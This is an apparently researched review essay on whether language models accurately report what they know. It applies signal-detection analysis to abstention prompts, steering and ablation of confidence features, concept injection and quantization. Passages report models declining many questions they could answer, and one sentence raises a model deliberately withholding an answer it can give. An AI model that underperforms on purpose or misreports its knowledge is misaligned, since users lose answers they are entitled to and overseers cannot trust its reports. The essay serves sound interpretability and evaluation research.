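Prompt wording can affect abstention even more than the stakes do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a prompt telling them to answer only if their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. When they had to answer, these models were right on 35 to 61% of questions, so the extra line must have made them decline many that they could answer.

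Developers can also change a model's caution from one generation to the next. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports on whether AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, hold back when they should. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), but the criterion moved towards acting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a higher d′ than GPT-5.4 and was also more willing to act.

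### How training shapes the report

Developers train a language model to predict text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and behave like an assistant. Ling and colleagues compared Google's Gemma models before and after instruction training. In the smaller models, the training raised accuracy but also made them choose "Unknown" more often. The difference largely disappeared in the bigger models. The researchers suggest that models learn from two kinds of example that look alike, questions with no answer and questions that are merely too hard.

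Training that penalizes wrong answers can also make models more cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained with heavier penalties seemed to set a stricter standard for answering and abstained on some problems that models with lighter penalties often solved. This is expected, since a model must decide whether to answer without being able to check that its answer is correct.

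Post-training can also raise or lower sensitivity. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. A simple classifier could tell the two apart from the models' internal activity, but the models' answers did not distinguish them, and post-training lowered the d′ of those answers by an average of 0.34. When asked whether negated statements were true, several models again failed to use information that the classifier could find, but post-training corrected their answers.

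In Laubrock's pilot tests, Claude Opus 4.6 identified no more than 14% of its own chat messages as AI-written with any prompt. Its confidence ratings still separated AI messages from human ones better than chance with every prompt, so its strong bias towards answering "human" hid some ability to tell them apart. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini's ratings tended to point the wrong way, which a shifted criterion can't explain.

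*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) examines a different kind of disclaimer, in which a model denies having preferences or experiences. In 4,595 conversations, 115 models each had to choose a creative-writing prompt for their own enjoyment, respond to it, and then describe what that had been like. Another model labelled the replies, and people checked a sample. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of first replies and denied experience in 18.0% of final replies. For GPT-5.1, these rates were 5% and 85%.

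DeTure says, plausibly, that companies train models to make these denials. Comparing finished models can't show this, because the denials could also come from the original training text or the wording of the questions. Comparing versions of one model before and after post-training, as Ling and Laubrock did, is a better test. The final questions also came with an introduction citing research on introspection in language models, which may have influenced the replies.

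A more basic problem is that there are no agreed cases in which a model's denial is true or false, so there are no hits or false alarms to score. DeTure treats a model's choice of prompt as evidence of a preference, but a model asked for a prompt has to produce something. The study shows that a model's reports about itself can change a great deal with the question, but it can't show whether training made those reports less accurate.

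### Answers that a model stores but rarely gives

A model may also contain an answer that it almost never produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They generated 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and compared ways of ranking the answers.

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer ranks higher. One example asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing them put three pairs in the correct order, and asking the model whether each answer was true put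 five in the correct order. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity ranked all eight correctly.

Across all questions, the classifier found about 40% more knowledge than the best method that used only the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

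If such a model said "I don't know" and then picked the right answer from a list, it would resemble a person with a name on the tip of the tongue. The disclaimer would accurately report what the model could recall, while the list would test what it could recognize. Any comparison between disclaimers and forced choices has to rule out this explanation. The researchers also trained the classifier on about 2,000 questions whose answers they knew, so it may have found information that the model itself can't use. Researchers have tried to determine whether the model can use it by altering models' internal activity.

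A model could also deliberately withhold an answer that it is able to give, and the disclaimer alone would not reveal this.

### Games in place of self-reports

Language models learn from human writing, including people's descriptions of their own minds, so a model's convincing statement about what it knows may be an imitation. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted tests from animal research to avoid relying on such statements.

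In the Delegate Game, a model tried to maximize its team's score by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate whose record it had seen. This resembles an opt-out task, except that the result of opting out depends on whether the teammate answers correctly. A model with access to its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

Many of the models did this to some extent. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the correlation between a model's earlier accuracy and its decision to answer was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. When Ackerman used the uncertainty in a model's probabilities instead of its accuracy, the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team do better than either player could have done alone, and it did so on two of the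 four sets.

Part of the weakness was bias. Some models seldom delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering. The models also relied on misleading cues. For example, several passed on questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those.

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could anticipate its usual answer could avoid it. For comparison, Ackerman also used a prompt saying that the answer had been lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Ackerman checked whether random choice, picking implausible options or added noise could explain the changes, and ruled out all three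 on both sets of test questions for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical detail. They measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. They also asked the models directly which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they often disagreed about individual pairs.

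Song and colleagues found that a model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities no better than another model's, once they allowed for how similar the models were. A model's judgements predicted the probabilities of a near-copy, trained from a different random starting point, about as well as its own. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its judgements should match its own probabilities better.

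Comparing a model with a near-copy is useful because it separates the model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of what such models generally do. Ackerman's correlations might shrink if a near-copy's uncertainty predicted a model's decisions equally well. However, near-copies have such similar probabilities that even real self-knowledge would give a model only a small advantage. When asked a direct question, a model might also draw on what it has read about grammar and ignore the probabilities that guide its ordinary writing.

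Models can learn to report more accurately on what they know. Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model, tested them all, and moved the original towards the copies that scored best. A copy that claimed to know earned two points if its answer was correct and none if it was wrong. A copy that said it did not know earned one point either way. A model that always said it did not know would therefore gain nothing by deliberately answering wrongly.

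Training improved a small Qwen model's confidence reports, raising type 2 d′ from 0.20 to 0.93, without improving its accuracy (43% before and 42% after). In a larger Qwen model, accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, so the improvement in its reports is harder to interpret. The larger model also became better at saying "I don't know" in a format that the training hadn't included.

Park and colleagues checked whether the small model was just recognizing familiar topics. They taught it facts about invented events, then trained its reports on ordinary trivia. Its type 2 d′ for the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. This is good evidence that the skill transfers to new knowledge, though the model had learned from only half of the invented questions. If the test included both halves, the model could have done well by recognizing the questions it had seen.

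### The same questions, asked two ways

An experiment closer to the monkeys' would ask a model the same questions in a forced-choice task and a yes-no task. It could use 1,000 real questions, each with one right and one wrong option, and 1,000 questions about invented people or events, which would serve as the trials with no target. In the forced-choice task, the model would have to pick an option for every real question. In the yes-no task, it would see a real or invented question with both options and say whether it knows which is right. Both tasks would show the options, so they would differ less in whether they test recall or recognition.

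If the model gets 85% of the forced choices right, its d′ is √2 × 1.04, or 1.47. In the yes-no task, a hit is a claim to know a real question and a false alarm is a claim to know an invented one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

so that zero is neutral and a positive number means caution. The table shows four possible results for a model with the same 85% in forced choice.

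| | Claims to know real questions | Claims to know invented questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 77% | 23% | 1.47 | 0 |
| Only cautious | 30% | 2.3% | 1.47 | 1.26 |
| Less sensitive and cautious | 30% | 15% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Less sensitive, leaning towards yes | 65% | 45% | 0.51 | −0.13 |

If a model says it does not know the answers to 70% of the real questions but gets 85% of them right, and it almost never claims to know the answer to an invented question, caution explains the whole pattern, even though it looks like blindsight. The results with a d′ of 0.51 would resemble those of monkeys T and A. The last row is the closest match because the monkeys lost sensitivity in the yes-no task without becoming cautious.

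If the model says it does not know the answers to 700 of the real questions, guessing would give about 350 right answers in the forced-choice task, and a score above 400 would be very unlikely by luck.

Even a clear gap in d′ could arise simply because the yes-no task is harder. It tests whether the model can tell a real question from an invented one, while the forced choice tests whether it can tell a right option from a wrong one. Yoshida and Isa dealt with a similar worry by using faint spots in the intact half of the monkeys' visual field. The equivalent here would be to test an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to abstain, on questions chosen so that it also scores 85% in forced choice. A gap that appeared only in the later version would be much more convincing.

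The model might also be able to tell which questions are invented, for example from odd names. To avoid this, experimenters could build on Park and colleagues' fictional facts by teaching the model half of a set of invented facts and using the other half as the trials with no target. They would then know exactly which facts the model had a chance to learn. The lessons should use different wording from the test, so that the model can't just recognize the questions.

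With two options per question, researchers could also calculate meta-d′ from confidence ratings on the forced choices. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) points out that meta-d′ isn't well defined for open-ended questions, because it assumes a choice between two alternatives.

Some models might say they do not know the answer to any question, real or invented. Their answers would then include no hits or false alarms, so they would give no usable d′. The experimenter could still compare the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", as Park and colleagues did in a separate analysis. If "yes" was consistently more probable for real questions than for invented ones, the model would still be sensitive to the difference, but its criterion would be too high for its answers to show it.

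## Changing what a language model says it knows by altering its internals, 2024 to 2026

A new prompt can change a model's disclaimers, but it also changes what the model has to process. The equivalent of an injection is to alter the model's internal activity while keeping the question the same, and to measure its answers and confidence reports separately. This is easier in a model than in a monkey because the experimenter can ask the same question with and without the alteration, and can apply it to a single word of the text. The model also has no recovery period in which to adapt, although its later layers still respond to the altered activity of the earlier ones.

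A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, which its layers update in turn. Many concepts correspond to a particular pattern in these numbers, known as a feature. A feature for basketball, for instance, is active when the text concerns basketball. In steering, the experimenter turns a feature up or down by adding a multiple of its pattern:

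new activity = old activity + strength × feature

A negative strength turns the feature down. In ablation, the experimenter removes a feature altogether or replaces part of the model's activity with an average. Ablation resembles silencing a region with muscimol, while steering is more like electrically stimulating MT.

### A signal for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found some features that were active almost only for known names and others that were active almost only for unknown names. For example, one was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another for the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

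The researchers next asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally refused to answer. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the model refused nearly all of them, and when they stopped it from using that feature, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent details about a nonexistent basketball player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in a Llama model.

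Steering could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. To answer such a question, later parts of the model retrieve facts from the position of the player's name. Ferrando and colleagues found that turning up the unknown-name feature made those parts draw less on that position, even when the name was familiar. The fact may therefore never have reached the place where the model forms its answer. If so, the refusal was accurate rather than a false denial of knowledge the model could still use, and the effect would be closer to V1 damage than to a prefrontal injection.

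Researchers would need a forced choice under the same steering, for example between the player's real birthplace and a wrong one, to tell whether the model still knows the fact, because counting refusals can't show this. If the model picked correctly as often as it did without steering, it would still know the fact.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name. Steering shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction, though only slightly for unknown names. Each feature pushed the reports in one direction, so the results look more like a shifted criterion than a lost ability to tell known names from unknown ones. The results don't include the reverse pattern either, because increasing refusals and then decreasing them changes the same measure twice. The steering was also strong, at about twice the normal size of the model's activity.

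In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the features that lead it to say it cannot answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and familiar names suppress them. The model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but apologizes when asked about the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin". If experimenters strengthen the features for known answers, it gives Batkin an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. If they weaken those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replies with a word such as "Underspecified".

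The last result is the closest to a case where a model says it doesn't know a fact that it does know. But it comes from a single question, with no test of whether the model could still pick basketball from a list, and no rates from which to calculate sensitivity or bias. The mechanism is also only partly understood. Turning up the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required activity well above the normal range.

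Without any intervention, the same model named a famous paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write when asked for a paper by him. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal, although it had no correct answer. When experimenters turned down the familiarity features far enough, the model refused. This signal therefore seems to follow how familiar a name is, not whether the model can answer. Critics suspect that monkeys' bets on familiar pictures also follow familiarity.

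### Turning confidence up and down

In the second part of the study in which GPT-4o could decline questions, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B because they needed access to the model's internal activity. They took 25 correct answers that the model had given with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and used the difference in average activity between the two sets as a steering pattern. They then gave the model 500 other questions, each with four possible answers and the option to decline.

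| | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Correct when it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 20% | 50% |

The last row follows from the other two. It implies that, if the model answered the other questions as before, it was right on about half of the extra questions it answered under the high push, compared with 25% for guessing. The model could therefore answer many of the questions it declined under the low push.

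Whether the model declined a question was also a poor guide to whether it could answer correctly, since it was nearly as accurate on the extra questions it answered under steering as on those it had answered all along. Steering mostly changed how willing it was to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it answered did fall slightly, but this could be because it was attempting harder ones. A forced-choice test on all 500 questions at each level of steering would show whether the fall came from harder questions or from steering making the model less accurate.

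Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The pulvinar experiment could not separate lower confidence from a higher threshold in this way. However, their measure of confidence includes the probability that the model gives to the option to decline. A drop in that probability is nearly the same as declining less often, so it can't explain much of why the model declines less. They also chose the answers for the steering pattern partly by this probability, so the pattern may partly represent declining itself.

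Other experiments have altered the confidence that models express in words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components. Ablating the ten most important components together lowered confidence much more than ablating any one of them, though by less than the sum of their separate effects. This is a change in bias, and it doesn't show that the ablation left the answers unchanged.

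*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports a more selective effect, on whether a model states something as possible or as certain. The researchers suppressed the 20 features most specific to possibility on prompts that called for an uncertain statement. As they reduced these features to 75%, 50%, 25% and then none of their normal activity, the model chose the correct wording 69%, 39%, 16% and 0% of the time, compared with 99% when they suppressed random features. With the possibility features fully suppressed, it used a confident "is" or "did" in all 206 cases. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to necessity, on prompts that called for certainty, had no effect.

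The second ablation is a good control, but the reverse pattern would require an ablation that made the model express doubt where it should be certain. The study's explanation for the asymmetry is that certainty is a widely distributed default that a few features can override. "Correct" also refers to the wording, so the result doesn't show what happened to the model's knowledge. A model that never expresses doubt has no hits, so its wording alone can't show whether it can no longer distinguish possible from certain or has just stopped expressing the difference.

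### Changing a rating after the answer

An experimenter can rule out any effect on the answer by intervening after the model has written it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) with three models, mainly Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. They put the model's own answer into a prompt, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

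Steering at the line break moved the rating up or down, but steering one token later had no effect. A model processes text in order, so its activity at the line break cannot depend on the request that comes afterwards. The model must therefore have computed something related to confidence before reaching that request.

That activity might have represented the content of the answer, with the model computing the rating later. To test this, the researchers copied the activity at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two trials with similar confidence did not produce this shift. In another test, they blocked the position that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer, and this had hardly any effect. With a short prompt, blocking it from drawing on the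 line break changed up to 21% of ratings, about twice as many as in a control condition.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer separately, rather than just reading off the signals that produced it. The probabilities the model assigned to its answer accounted for 10% of the variation in its confidence ratings, while activity at the line break accounted for 38%. But ratings based on a noisy copy of those probabilities would also be only weakly related to them, and activity at the line break would predict such ratings better because it would include the noise. The ratings were in fact slightly worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.71 against 0.75, where 0.5 is chance).

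The better evidence comes from the position where the model produces the first word of its answer. Steering or disrupting activity there did not change the rating, which is hard to explain if the rating depends directly on the signals that generate the answer.

This design guarantees unchanged performance, as would a drug that took effect only after a monkey had answered. The unchanged performance is therefore less of a finding, but the design rules out a small, undetected loss of performance, which remained possible after the memory injections. Steering the rating up or down changes bias. The closest equivalent of an injection was replacing the activity at the line break with an average from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, but the researchers scored the disruption by how much the ratings changed, which doesn't show whether metacognitive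 sensitivity fell.

A double dissociation would also require an alteration at the earlier position that made the answers worse while the ratings still tracked which ones were right. The null result there does not show this, because the answer was already in the prompt and could not change.

### Misreporting information that the model still uses

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misname the language of a passage while continuing it in the correct one. They did this by altering patterns of activity linked to what the model might say. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern that, averaged over many texts, made the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later. About 25 of these patterns are typically active at a time, and together they account for at most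 a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the pattern for "French" while it processed the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
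| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The results were much the same across eight passages. In a similar experiment with 11 passages, a swap changed how many characters the model said would fit on a line, in one case from 46 to 65, but the model still started new lines in the right places.

Here the researchers measured performance and report under the same intervention, and the information clearly survived, since it continued to guide the model's writing. But the model made a false report about the passage, not about its own confidence, and it didn't disclaim any knowledge. The swap also changed its answers about authors and greetings, which are ordinary uses of the information. The division seems to be between tasks that use the name of the language as a step and tasks that don't, which only partly matches the division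 between reporting and performing.

The swap replaced one answer with another, so there was no criterion to shift. A double dissociation would also need an intervention that made the model continue in French while correctly naming the passage's language as Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the ten most active patterns at each position. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to nearly zero. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, but the ablated model did much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on trivia questions that required it to produce an answer. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the results suggest that a model could lose the ability to recall an answer and still recognize it in a list.

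A weaker version of the ablation changed how Sonnet 4.5 described experience. The model normally used vivid language when asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, but with the ablation it described its processing in a detached, mechanical way. Its description of someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years changed in the same way. The ablation therefore seems to have removed a general way of writing about experience rather than an ability specific to self-report.

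### Planting a concept

Researchers can also test a model's self-reports by adding a pattern to its internal activity and asking whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", then added the pattern for a concept on some trials. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injections on about 20% of trials, and less capable models did much worse.

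The hit rate was only 20%, but there were very few false alarms, so the low hit rate could mostly reflect caution rather than poor sensitivity. If the false-alarm rate was 1%, for example, d′ would be about 1.5, and a model with that sensitivity could pick the altered trial from a pair about 85% of the time. The design measures false alarms, which many of the steering experiments do not, but it gives the model no other task to perform, so it can't show a dissociation between report and performance in either direction.

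Naming a planted concept is also different from detecting one. Gurnee and colleagues started a model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model would have named something whether or not a concept had been planted. With nothing planted, the most likely next word was "elephant". Planting the pattern for "lightning" made the model name lightning instead.

They also found that a concept could be present in a model's activity without appearing in its report. They split the activity for each concept into a part made up of patterns linked to words, which held only 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. Planting the small part usually led the model to report the concept, but planting the remainder seldom did, even at several times the strength. This shows that the model's reports depend on a particular part of its activity, but not whether the model could use the remainder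 for anything else.

A more basic objection is that a model may detect only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the trials with altered activity in Lindsey's design were also the only unusual ones. They added a third kind of trial, which left the activity unaltered but used prompt lines such as "You are obsessed with X" to push the model towards a concept.

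Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B largely reproduced the original result when they could report only an injection or no manipulation. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers added an option for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. Llama tended to report an injection whatever had happened, and Qwen tended to report no manipulation. Gemma 3 27B also succeeded with two options and failed with three.

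The original test can't establish that a model monitors its own activity. Singh and colleagues compare the model with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activity passes a threshold. Such a program would detect many injections without representing anything about its own states.

The third condition is demanding, however. A prompt about an obsession does change the model's internal activity, so a model that reported an unusual thought would be wrong only about where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source. They also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used. They conclude only that the models might have such an ability, but that these successes are not evidence of it.

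They make a similar point about experiments in which a model learns, from examples, to predict labels that researchers calculated from its internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell nearly to what they would have scored by always giving the most common label.

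### Damage that a model does not report

Quantization stores the numbers that make up a model with fewer bits, which saves memory but can make the model worse. Unlike a planted concept, which is brief, it changes the model for as long as the model runs. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested whether quantized models can detect such a decline. Anosognosia is a condition in which people with brain damage fail to recognize their own impairment.

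Izawa and colleagues quantized four open models from 16 bits to 8 or 4, then asked the models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits they used. The researchers used 240 versions of the questions to avoid effects of wording and order. The replies at 8 bits were much like those at 16. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but others hardly changed, and the results varied widely with the quantization method. The researchers attribute the shifts to generally poorer performance. Showing the models text they had written themselves did not help them answer.

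Quantization did, however, clearly change the models' internal activity. From the first quantized layer through the middle layers, a simple classifier could tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart with nearly 100% accuracy, where chance was 33%. In the last third of the layers, its accuracy dropped but stayed above 80%. Given only the models' text output, it was right less than 40% of the time. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, found a milder gap of this kind in unaltered models. The probabilities that those models assigned to their answers reflected weaknesses that their stated predictions missed.

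The classifier had an advantage over the models because it had learned from labelled examples of all three versions. A quantized model has access only to its own current activity and cannot compare it with that of the full-precision version. Izawa and colleagues therefore trained a small addition to the model on all three versions, and it learned to report the number of bits. But it failed on quantization methods that were not used in training, and even on different settings of a method that was. It had apparently learned to attach labels to particular patterns rather than to recognize a loss of precision.

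The comparison with 16-bit models helps distinguish detection from a general tendency to say "quantized". Miyamoto's monkeys could bet sensibly before the injected drug took effect, so the experiment could show that they had lost that ability. The 16-bit models, like the quantized ones, could not reliably report their own precision. They had no such ability for quantization to impair, so quantization could not have produced either half of a double dissociation.
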